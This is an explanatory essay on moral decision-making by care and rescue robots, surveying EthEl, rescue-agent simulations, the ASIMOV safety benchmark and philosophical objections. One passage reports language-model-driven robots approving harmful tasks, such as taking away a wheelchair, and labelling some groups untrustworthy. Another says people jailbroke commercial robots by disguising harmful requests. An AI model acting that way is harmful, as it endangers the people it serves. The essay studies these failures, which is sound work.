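
Each difference is the score for reminding minus the score for waiting. A person caring for the patient tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm could result from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop. The robot also needs the same information about the drug's benefit.

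Suppose a heart drug is due at noon, and missing it would do the maximum harm, 2, after four hours. The robot raises the harm steadily, by half a point an hour. Reminding the patient scores −1 for autonomy because it puts some pressure on her, while waiting scores +1, so the difference is −2, which the principle just allows. (These numbers are invented.)

| Time | Harm score for reminding | Harm score for waiting | Difference | Remind? |
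|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 12:30 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| 13:00 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Yes |

The robot reminds her at one o'clock. If she ignores it, the robot makes a similar comparison between telling a nurse and leaving her alone. If the pill were a vitamin, and missing it did no harm and lost a benefit of only 1, the robot would never remind her, because the benefit difference could not exceed 2 and the threshold is 3. For a painkiller with a benefit of 2 that is lost over six hours, the difference would reach the threshold at half past four.

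EthEl therefore treats the vitamin and the heart drug differently without a separate rule for each. The fixed response to a refused tablet could not do this. But a person has already made the hardest judgement by entering how much harm a missed dose will do. If the care home uses only a few drugs, a nurse could get the same result by writing "remind after one hour" next to the heart drug. The learned principle is more useful when harm, benefit and autonomy combine in ways nobody has listed.

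The 14 correct answers are encouraging and show that the program can extend experts' judgements consistently, but they come from a very small set of cases that people had already put into numbers. They are not evidence that patients do better with EthEl, or that it could determine whether a particular refusal was autonomous.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the method to a robot's whole working day, both in simulation and on a real machine. The robot could charge its battery, look for tasks, talk to the patient, remind her, warn her or notify someone. It ranked these actions using a learned principle that covered seven duties, then took the highest-ranked one. One of the duties was to stay ready for work, so a low battery counted as a moral reason to recharge. This avoids part of Scheutz's problem with energy use, because the robot no longer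 has to combine a practical consideration with a moral one. But it now has to learn from the experts' examples how much readiness matters compared with preventing harm.

The Andersons hoped robots would do more than make decisions about medication reminders. In Scientific American, they imagine two residents of a care home who want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to the one who missed her favourite programme the day before and explains to the other why this is fair. They make clear that this scene is theoretical and that their robot's actual principle covered medication reminders.

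### A robot that learns each user's values

EthEl applies the same principle to every patient, although some may welcome reminders and others may hate them. Misselhorn proposes a care system that would learn each user's moral values, first through training and then through everyday contact. For example, it would learn whether someone cares more about privacy or about avoiding health risks, and treat them accordingly.

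With EthEl's numbers, the system could raise the harm threshold from 1 to 2 for a woman who resents reminders, so that it waits until two o'clock instead of one before mentioning her heart drug. Misselhorn compares such a system to a moral prosthesis because it would help people who cannot manage alone to go on living by their own standards. She intends it only for people who can make basic decisions about their lives but need physical help. She also insists that nobody should have to accept care from a robot, and that its use must not leave people lonely.

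Misselhorn's proposal is a design, so there are no results to report. The robot's learning could easily go wrong. A patient who gives in after the third reminder may agree that her health comes first, or she may just be tired of arguing, and the robot would have to tell which. Someone whose memory is failing may also leave the group the design is meant for without anybody noticing.

Winfield, by contrast, thinks the safest robots have no ethical settings that a user can adjust, because the user might choose harmful ones. The two ideas are compatible if the robot learns only within limits that its makers have fixed. It could learn when to remind its user of something, for example, but its makers would decide whether it calls for help when she collapses. The user would still make many of the moral judgements, but the robot would need enough judgement of its own to apply her values to situations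 she had not discussed with it.

### Simulated rescuers that depart from their orders

A robot that follows its user's values may still receive an order that conflicts with somebody else's needs. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, studied this in a search and rescue simulation. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims and five hazardous areas, which a moral rule forbids it to enter. Its user orders it to rescue one particular victim. It can carry two victims at once and has to reach each one within 45 units of time. On the way, it may come within five squares of other victims it has no orders to save.

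The researchers compared five versions of the software:

- The *amoral* agent goes for the assigned victim and ignores both the hazards rule and the other victims.
- The *utilitarian* agent also picks up other victims whenever this improves a score.
- The *deontic* agent, named after the philosophical term for duties, goes for the assigned victim but avoids the hazards.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent picks up others if this improves the score and avoids the hazards.
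- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The score is:

`U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time`

Suppose another victim is four squares away, with no hazards in between. Picking her up earns 50 points, minus 4 for time, so the utilitarian agent goes to her. In the researchers' example, the vehicle sets out for John, turns aside for Sheila, and reaches John too late.

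Each agent ran the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Entering a hazardous square broke the rule in both, but it took five extra units of time in the first and no extra time in the second.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, hazards slow the vehicle | Assigned victim rescued, hazards do not slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
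| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent did best overall when hazards slowed the vehicle. It saved the most people on average and carried out its orders about as often as the deontic agent, which saved nobody else along the way. When hazards did not slow the vehicle, it still saved more people than the utilitarian-deontic agent, with an average of 1.54 against 1.36. Neither agent ever entered a hazardous area.

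Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate part of moral decision-making, alongside producing good results and obeying rules. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to utilitarianism, because the utilitarian agent calculates its score only up to when it picks up the extra victim. If John dies ten steps later, the loss of 100 points doesn't affect the decision. A utilitarian agent that calculated further ahead would have predicted that saving Sheila meant losing John, and might have matched the dutiful agent by planning both rescues.

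The second condition also reveals a weakness in the agents that avoid hazards. Entering a hazard no longer delayed anybody and caused no other harm in the simulation, so a human rescuer would probably have driven through. The amoral agent reached all 1,000 assigned victims, but the deontic and dutiful agents each failed in about 189 scenarios. They let people die by following a rule that no longer had a visible purpose, and they had no way to determine what the rule was for.

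These agents depart from their orders only in ways their designers chose beforehand. The most successful addition, checking whether there is still time to reach John, is ordinary planning that engineers could build into a rescue robot as a design constraint. A stronger case for moral judgement would need a situation in which the robot had to decide whether the promise to John or the rule about hazards should still be kept.

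### Robots that language models direct

In all these experiments, the designers had listed the morally relevant facts. A robot directed by a language model can take in a photograph and a spoken request, and may recognise a danger that nobody listed. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a large test of this ability, the ASIMOV benchmark. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" to mean the countless common-sense limits that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

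Real accidents are too dangerous to stage, so the researchers had AI models invent them. They took ordinary photographs from robots' cameras and used an image generator to add something risky, such as a small child or a chainsaw. Another model wrote several contexts for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each context. For example, an instruction to cut a table leg with the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table. The researchers also turned American hospital records of injuries into written scenarios and added dilemmas from science fiction. The collection contains almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them.

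The model judges whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with the human labels. Some questions require it to look closely at the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" may be harmless or painful depending on what the picture shows.

The researchers also tried giving the models a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, along with each question. They generated most of these constitutions from the invented scenes. Whenever a model described a dangerous situation, it also wrote a rule to prevent it, and the researchers merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists. With the best constitution, agreement with people reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with no constitution or with one written by people.

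Rules of this kind have exceptions, so the researchers used a model to search for them. The model generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong answer, amended the rule, and repeated this until it found no more cases. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would prevent it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law requires it to minimise harm. Amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

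Much the same happened to Scheutz's care robot, whose engineers repaired a fixed rule until it became a simple form of moral weighing. Unlike the prohibition "never injure anyone", "minimise harm" requires a robot to compare harms, and the constitution doesn't explain how. The more general the rules become, the more the model interpreting them has to decide. One generated constitution requires the robot to get consent before any action. A robot that took this literally would ask a falling patient for permission to catch her. A good language model probably wouldn't take it literally, but then the patient's safety would depend on the model's judgement rather than on the rule.

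Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions work better when the underlying model has been corrupted, while short ones depend on the model already behaving well. They do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. They want people to review and edit the rules, and they warn that their constitutions are for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

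The model's answers agreed with the human labels 84.3 per cent of the time, so they differed on almost one question in six. The researchers chose difficult situations, and most of a robot's day is uneventful, so a robot wouldn't necessarily do something wrong once in every six actions. People also disagree about what is undesirable. But a robot that misjudged one difficult request in six would be a poor choice for someone living alone. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark, which adds videos of safe scenes that turn dangerous, to test whether a model notices and intervenes.

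Independent researchers have found more serious faults. In the 2025 journal article *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested several popular language models on decisions a robot might face. In one set of tests, they varied only the description of a person. Models labelled people untrustworthy when they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not when they were described as "European" or "able-bodied". In another set, the researchers asked whether a robot should carry out various harmful tasks. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously hurt somebody, and some approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane.

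Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often current ones would fail, but the kind of failure still matters. The models learned to distrust people who cannot speak from their training data, without anyone designing them to, much as the computer in Moor's example started sending spam because of a virus. Engineers can forbid a robot to take anyone's walking frame, but a nurse may properly ask it to move one while she helps the patient into bed. A robot that can't tell this request from an order to deprive the patient of the frame will either refuse a reasonable request or accept a cruel one.

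In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues showed that people could also get commercial robots to accept harmful tasks they would normally refuse by disguising the requests. Sermanet and colleagues found that reminding models that the situation was real helped them reject such requests, and that one of their amended constitutions blocked all the examples they tried. They also describe, but have not built, an independent "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body. It would work like the shield in the corridor, except that its guarantee would depend on a language model's judgement instead of a calculation about speed and distance.

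### Do correct answers show moral competence?

A model could score well on all these tests without any real understanding, by repeating what people usually say about similar cases. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, called this the *facsimile problem* in *Nature* in 2026. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains the underlying distinction between *moral performance*, which means giving answers that seem ethical, and *moral competence*, which means giving them because of an understanding of what makes an action right or wrong.

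Haas and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and a small difference in context can change which ones matter. People around the world hold different moral views, so evaluators cannot grade a model that serves all of them against a single list of right answers.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of test. Adversarial tests are designed to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests look for positive evidence of competence. One example concerns a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, so a model that matches patterns may condemn it. A competent model would distinguish it from incest and discuss the relevant issues, such as the effects on a child whose grandfather is also the biological father.

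We could test a care robot in the same way. If a patient refuses a tablet, the colour of her pyjamas should not affect what the robot does, but a belief that the tablet is poison should. Passing many such pairs of tests would show that the robot responded to the right facts, but not whether it understood anything the way a person does.

Haas and colleagues argue that designers need evidence of competence even when a robot keeps giving good answers, because competence is probably the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. Simple statistics support the argument. If a model agreed with people on all 1,140 labelled instructions in the ASIMOV benchmark, we could be 95 per cent confident only that it would get fewer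 than about one in 380 similar questions wrong. The perfect score would be very weak evidence of how well it would answer questions unlike those in the benchmark.

The argument is weaker for a machine with a narrow job. The dilemma that the Andersons gave MedEthEx had only 18 cases, so they could check every answer without needing to ask whether the program understood the cases. A general-purpose home robot will face cases that no test included, so its makers have to rely on its reasons applying to those cases too.

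Current tests may also make the task too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize most tests for mainly checking whether a model's verdicts match people's. In a related study, Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues point out that the standard scenarios already pick out the morally important facts. They compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the standard scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

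A robot at home always faces the second kind of scenario, because nobody will tell it that the patient's silence is relevant but the radio isn't, or that half a grapefruit on a breakfast tray is a reason to delay a heart tablet.

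## Are there moral decisions that robots should not make, however capable they are?

Some philosophers would keep certain decisions away from robots even if robots learned to notice the half grapefruit and the patient's silence, and their answers matched a good nurse's in every test anyone could devise. Their objections concern what a machine is, who is responsible for what it does, who chooses its values, and what happens to people who let it make their moral decisions.

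### Can something that feels nothing make a moral judgement?

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, concludes that such a creature could not be a moral agent. It might give to charity or betray people, but it would never feel pain, empathy or guilt. She concludes that algorithms and robots can't be moral agents either, because they copy some of what people do but feel nothing.

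Véliz argues mainly that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like. A robot's software might give "relieve pain" a weight of 8 and "protect privacy" a weight of 5, but on this view these are only items on a list with numbers beside them. A being that feels nothing doesn't value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz therefore treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as a single category. She thinks a machine would have to be able to feel before it could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately.

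Véliz also asks whether robots have the kind of autonomy that morality requires. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without human help, but a tornado does that too. Moral agents govern themselves by reasons that they can reflect on and endorse. Doctors ask for patients' consent because patients have values of their own, whereas nobody needs an algorithm's permission to change or delete it. She adds that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently.

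This last point is now harder to defend. If a language model directs a robot, someone can tell the robot that a patient grimaces because of an old injury, and it may stop offering him painkillers. Véliz could answer that the explanation is just another input to a calculation, and that the robot cares about neither the explanation nor the patient. But then her argument rests entirely on the robot's lack of feeling, because the robot does respond to reasons as far as anyone can observe.

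Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. They doubted that a machine could reproduce human moral judgement, but argued that even a weapon that made the same choices as a conscientious soldier, or better ones, would not make them for the right reasons. Its choices would therefore be morally deficient in at least one respect. They compared such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does not care why other people are off limits.

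The comparison with a sociopath is less troubling for a robot that relieves pain. We distrust the sociopath partly because he may break the rules when nobody is watching, whereas we are assuming that the robot behaves well. A patient may still want someone to care about her, which the robot can't do, but that is a reason to send her a visitor as well rather than to withhold the painkiller. A large benefit, such as fewer deaths, can also outweigh a deficiency elsewhere.

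Floridi and Sanders defended what they called "mind-less morality" in 2004. They count something as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable and can cause moral good or evil, whatever goes on inside it. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives although it thinks it is playing a game. They distinguish being the source of a wrong from being to blame for it. People can correct, disconnect or delete a harmful program without blaming it.

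Their test is very broad. A heating controller that learns to save energy and lets an old man's bedroom get dangerously cold would arguably qualify as a moral agent, because it interacts with its surroundings, acts unaided, adapts and does harm. Yet no fact about the man's welfare ever affects what it does. The test therefore identifies machines that people need to watch, whether or not those machines can make moral decisions.

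Misselhorn takes a position between theirs and Véliz's. On her account, a machine with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can make moral decisions but can't be responsible for them, because responsibility requires free will and real intentionality. She also admits that these machines, which she calls functional moral agents, have only part of human morality. Engineers can give a robot a state that, like sympathy, makes it hurry when someone is in distress, but nobody knows how to give it the feeling.

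Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that moral agents must be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that people are good at recognising moral agents but cannot know who else is conscious, so they cannot be using consciousness as a criterion. An obvious reply is that we do know other people are conscious. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, but this weakens it, because people have had little practice at recognising non-human moral agents and may not be good at it.

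Gudmunsen still thinks most artificial systems are not moral agents, but for a different reason. On this view, a moral agent must be autonomous as well as respond to moral reasons, and a machine that gets its moral responses from its designers or experts is not autonomous because it defers to them. Gudmunsen suggests machines might acquire their own values by evolving in simulated environments. Such machines could interest philosophers who want a non-human view of morality, but a care home would have good reason to prefer a robot that defers.

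If noticing what matters requires feeling, robots that lack it will do badly in tests, and people can keep them out of jobs for that reason. If they do well, their lack of feeling is a good reason not to call them compassionate and not to blame them. It is a reason to stop them from making a decision only if the person affected is owed a decision-maker who understands what she is going through.

### Decisions that belong to someone

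Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases his objection on the nature of ethics rather than consciousness. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. The father left no instructions, but he had spent his career as a philosopher arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

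Sparrow compares Adam to Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a recommended garage decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles are both sensible, because anyone with the right skills could solve their problems for them, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can say they relied on the best available. Adam cannot say that, because the decision about his father was his own, and any remorse will be about what he did, not what the app calculated. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to conclude that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a mathematical problem does not.

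He accepts that people facing a dilemma may need advice. Doctors can tell Adam how his father is likely to live, and a book on ethics might suggest a new way to think about the choice. But he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced something similar, because part of its authority comes from that person's life, and a machine has no such life to draw on.

Sparrow is right that Adam behaves badly. But Adam's main fault is that he stopped thinking, and he could have done that by obeying a priest or an uncle. It would be hard to object if he had used the app to find considerations he had missed and then made up his own mind. His decision also plainly belongs to one person, as does a patient's decision to refuse her tablets. A robot that overrules the patient takes that decision away from her, just as a nurse would.

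Other moral decisions don't belong to anyone in this way. When two strangers arrive at a hospital with one free bed, neither has a special claim on the judgement of the doctor on duty. They need a fair and well-informed choice. The family of the patient who doesn't get the bed might take some comfort in knowing the choice troubled the doctor, but they would surely give that up for a better chance that the patient survived. Sparrow's argument therefore gives a much stronger reason to keep robots out of decisions about a person's own life and closest relationships than out of decisions about how institutions treat strangers.

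### Who is responsible for what the robot did?

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains, accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences, and technology complicates this. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which a learning machine causes a wrong and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. In 2007 Sparrow used the idea to argue against autonomous weapons. As Misselhorn summarises his argument, a gap arises when a weapon violates the law or ethics of war and three conditions hold:

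- Nobody intentionally programmed it to do so.
- Nobody could have foreseen that using it would have this result.
- Nobody had control over it once it had started operating.

The weapon isn't responsible either, so nobody is. Sparrow thinks someone must always be able to answer for a killing in war, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Whether people are responsible for harm a robot causes depends largely on how precisely they have to foresee it. Suppose a company rents out 1,000 care robots, each robot makes 50 decisions a day about its patient, and one decision in a million causes a serious injury. The robots make 18.25 million decisions a year, so they will injure about 18 people a year. The company cannot know who will be injured, but it can predict roughly how many people will be, and it rents out the robots anyway. It is responsible for imposing that risk, even if nobody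 chose the act that injured a particular patient. A gap in responsibility remains for kinds of harm that nobody had any reason to expect. But people can still ask a company to justify releasing a robot whose behaviour it knows it cannot predict.

Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility as a practical problem that laws and conventions can solve. If a robot is not responsible at all, its developer, owner or user is. The main danger is then that people will blame the robot instead, as they tend to do in experiments. If people think a robot is partly responsible, the law can assign the rest. Formosa and Ryan cite a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that all users of self-driving cars should pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium, because each exposes other people to some risk.

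If the company's 18 or so injuries cost an average of £100,000 each in compensation, the premium would be about £1,825 a year for each robot. Such a scheme would pay victims without a long argument about who was at fault. But if every manufacturer's robots cost the same to insure, the company would gain nothing by making its own safer, so insurers would need to charge more for models that injure more people.

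Compensation also leaves what John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*. The family of an injured patient may want to see someone punished, and a payment from a common fund won't satisfy that wish. Formosa and Ryan, following Sven Nyholm, reply that people should think about networks of people who share responsibility instead of looking for a single culprit. They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be legally and even morally responsible for a bite without having full control over the dog.

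The comparison with a dog owner works well if the owner has trained the dog and decides when to let it off the lead. Someone who rents a care robot has done neither. She can't inspect its software, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. The company that trains it and sends the updates is more like the dog's owner than she is. Sharing responsibility also makes it easy for each person in the network to blame someone else. At least one of them should have a definite duty to find out what happened, explain it to the family and get the robot changed. The law could require the company to name that person before the robot starts work.

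These remedies answer worries about care better than they answer Sparrow's argument about war. A civilian injured by an autonomous weapon can rarely sue its manufacturer, and nobody has insured her. In a care home, a possible responsibility gap is a reason to assign responsibility beforehand, and perhaps to delay using the robots until someone accepts it, but not to deny them every moral decision.

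### Whose values should it follow?

People disagree about ethics, so any values that engineers give a robot will conflict with somebody's. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about more than this suggests. Every plausible moral theory forbids killing people for fun, and people broadly agree on the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics. Where people still disagree, they have to make decisions anyway, and nobody thinks the disagreement disqualifies them. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* adds that supporters of different theories can accept the same basic standards for different reasons, so programmers need not wait for philosophers to settle their disputes.

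The article also warns against using opinion polls to fill the remaining gaps, because a widespread belief can be wrong. Sparrow gives slavery as an example.

Disagreement matters more for robots than for people in one respect, because many robots can run the same software. Suppose 700 of a country's 1,000 nurses would call a doctor when a confused patient refuses food, and the other 300 would first sit with the patient for an hour. Patients meet both kinds of nurse, and the nurses can argue and learn from one another. If robots replace them all and run software based on the majority view, the second approach disappears, and so does the chance to find out whether it works better.

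Misselhorn starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called *reasonable pluralism*, the disagreement that will always persist among free people who reason well. She would let a robot follow its user's values if it affects only that user. A robot that acts in public and affects other people's vital interests should follow laws that a democracy has passed. She notes that Germans disagree deeply about abortion and assisted dying, but most find the legal rules acceptable, and those rules can change. In 2020, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on organised help with suicide.

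She also points out a weakness in this comparison. Abortion laws limit a person's options but leave the choice to her, whereas a law specifying whom robots must save would determine the choice. It may be understandable for a driver to swerve to save a child instead of an old man, but a law requiring every car to do so would be age discrimination.

The distinction between private and public robots is useful, but few robots affect only one person. An elderly woman's values can reasonably determine how often her robot reminds her to take her tablets. But she might want it to film her cleaner secretly, or to keep the door shut when the visiting nurse is black. Although the robot works in her home and serves only her, her values cannot settle how it treats them. It would have to follow her values on some questions and the law on others, and sometimes it would need to recognise which kind it faced.

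### What people may lose

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 that people could lose moral skills if machines exercise those skills for them. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people acquire good judgement through practice. Formosa and Ryan take the worry seriously, since losing moral judgement would matter more than losing a skill like hand weaving. But they point out that a single moral machine in a laboratory would not deprive anyone of practice. People would still use their judgement with friends and family and in elections, and they could rehearse difficult choices in video games. Formosa and Ryan also argue that it would be perverse to reject better moral decisions just so that people can keep making worse ones.

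There is better evidence about technical skills than about moral ones. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had started using software that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This suggests that experienced people can lose a skill within months. However, the study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth is very different from judging whether a frightened man really means no.

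This matters most where people are supposed to supervise robots. Suppose patients on a ward refuse something 20 times a week, and a robot handles 19 of these refusals and passes the hardest one to a nurse. She will handle 52 refusals a year instead of 1,040, all of them difficult. Aviation authorities encourage pilots to fly by hand regularly for a similar reason, and a hospital could give nurses a share of the routine cases. Otherwise, nobody on the ward may eventually be able to tell whether the robot's decisions are better, as Formosa and Ryan assume in their last reply.

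Bernard Williams raised a different problem, which applies to moral reasoning in general. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man first considers whether his principles allow him to prefer his wife, he has "one thought too many". Misselhorn adds that it would be just as inappropriate for him to work out in advance what he would do if there were two strangers, or fifty. Some acts express a relationship, and justifying them by a general rule damages that relationship.

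A rescue robot has no family, so it can treat everyone as a stranger without betraying anybody, but the people who instruct it may face a harder choice. A couple who bought a home robot that could carry people out of a fire might have to tell it whether to fetch their son or their daughter first. If they were rescuing the children themselves, they would grab whichever child they could reach, without having to rank them. The robot's makers could spare them this decision with a rule such as "take the nearest person". They could also have the robot choose at random, but Misselhorn thinks that this fails to respect the value of a life, and that one choice may be better than the other in a particular case.

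She also describes a deeper objection, which she connects with Kant. Morality may be a practice among beings who can make claims on one another, give reasons and answer for what they do, and a robot cannot take part in that practice, however good its decisions are. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about people who spend months applying for jobs and get only automatic rejections. No person has ever considered these applicants, though the software may be as fair as an average recruiter.

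The article's best example is criminal sentencing, where a judge may have a range of reasonable sentences for a given crime and no fact makes one of them uniquely correct. Software could give everyone who commits the same crime the same sentence, which some people would consider fairer. But a human judge can choose a lighter sentence out of mercy, perhaps hoping that the offender has really repented. Programmers could tell a machine to choose the lightest reasonable sentence whenever it detects remorse, but the offender would then be receiving the result of a rule instead of a kindness from another person.

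Mercy, forgiveness and apology depend on who gives them, unlike most decisions in care. The article itself suggests that in diagnosing cancer the human factor may not matter at all compared with accuracy, and that an elderly person may be less embarrassed if a robot helps them bathe. It also makes much the same point as the Andersons, that a robot may be better than no help at all.

### Objections to all moral machines and objections to some uses

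Formosa and Ryan complain that critics often reject all moral machines because of an objection to one kind of machine or one way of using it. Véliz and Sparrow do make a general objection, because they deny that any foreseeable kind of machine could be a moral agent. But someone could agree with them and still let a robot weigh a missed dose of medicine against a patient's refusal to take it, as long as nobody treated the robot as a moral agent afterwards.

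Another general objection is that it would be wrong to build moral agents and then keep them as slaves. Formosa and Ryan reply that this applies to machines with consciousness and free will, if anyone ever builds them, not to a car with a simple rule about harm. They think abusing a very humanlike robot could still be indirectly wrong, because it might encourage people to treat one another badly. A further objection is that the money spent on this research could do more good in hospitals and schools, but that applies equally to most research.

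The remaining objections concern particular uses. Young children may believe that a robot has emotions and become attached to it in ways that make it harder to bond with people. Relatives may use a companion robot as an excuse to stop visiting. A robot might also deceive someone with dementia for what its program treats as a good reason, such as getting her to take her medicine. None of these objections applies to a robot that helps healthy adults in an office. The most serious objections are to autonomous weapons. A weapon may misidentify civilians, and some philosophers think that leaving a machine to kill people shows contempt for their humanity. Formosa and Ryan, who support moral machines in general, say there are good reasons either to ban robots designed to kill or to think very carefully before using them.

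### Misselhorn's three guidelines

Misselhorn finds a moratorium on selling moral machines reasonable while such questions are open, but she also draws three guidelines from the debate for people who design them:

1. Moral machines should promote people's autonomy and not interfere with it.
2. Artificial systems should not make decisions about the life and death of human beings.
3. People must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

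The guideline about life and death is aimed mainly at autonomous weapons. Misselhorn is also wary of self-driving cars, because a car that tried to minimise harm in a crash would need some definition of whom it may hit. This worry is weaker if cars simply brake.

The guideline is harder to apply to a robot that must act before any person can decide. Suppose an elderly woman's heart stops while she is alone with a robot that can do chest compressions but has lost its connection. Without treatment, her chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent with every minute. Starting compressions would be a decision about life and death. If the robot's makers have forbidden such decisions and it does nothing, she will die because of a rule meant to protect people like her. Misselhorn's examples are about killing, so she probably doesn't intend this result, but her wording allows it.

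Now suppose the woman has signed an order refusing resuscitation. A robot that holds back is carrying out her decision rather than making its own, and the guideline about autonomy supports it. But suppose she told it yesterday that she was determined to live until her granddaughter's wedding in June. She may have changed her mind about the order, or she may not have been thinking about it. Compressions can break ribs, and they may force on her the treatment she refused. But a doctor who arrives later can stop treatment, while nobody can reverse her death. The makers could therefore instruct the robot, when it is in real doubt, to choose the action that leaves people able to decide later, and to keep calling for help.

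That instruction reduces the robot's part in the decision but doesn't remove it. The robot still has to judge whether a patient's remark about a wedding casts real doubt on her signed do-not-resuscitate order. If it can't, it will either ignore everything she has said since signing or resuscitate her because of any cheerful remark about the future.

A robot in a fire may be unable to postpone a decision. If it can carry out only one of two unconscious people, it has to leave the other, and waiting outside would leave both. People can decide beforehand that it should take whoever it is most likely to get out alive, and that it must never compare the worth of their lives. The robot then estimates distances and chances, while its makers and the public authorities are responsible for the priority. A better version of Misselhorn's guideline would forbid robots to decide that someone should die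 or whose life matters more, but would let them try to save people under priorities that humans have set. It would still rule out weapons that choose whom to kill. A weapon can usually hold its fire and leave the decision to a person, although people on its own side may sometimes die as a result.

The guideline about autonomy also needs some qualification, because one person's freedom can conflict with another's. For example, a robot that promoted only its user's autonomy would film the cleaner if the user asked it to, even if the cleaner objected.

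The guideline about responsibility is the most demanding for the people around the robot. Some people suggest that a user could accept responsibility by pressing a button before the machine starts. Misselhorn thinks it unfair to make the user fully responsible, because the programmers' algorithms determine most of what the machine does. Even a person watching the machine may not have the time or the independent information to correct it. To be responsible in a substantial sense, someone needs to know what the robot may do and be able to restrict it before it does harm.

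Nobody had that power when the woman's heart stopped, but several people had it earlier. Her doctor recorded the order and could have asked her again whether she still meant it. The manufacturer wrote the instruction about doubt. The care service knew how often the connection failed and chose to leave her alone with a robot that would have to act without help.
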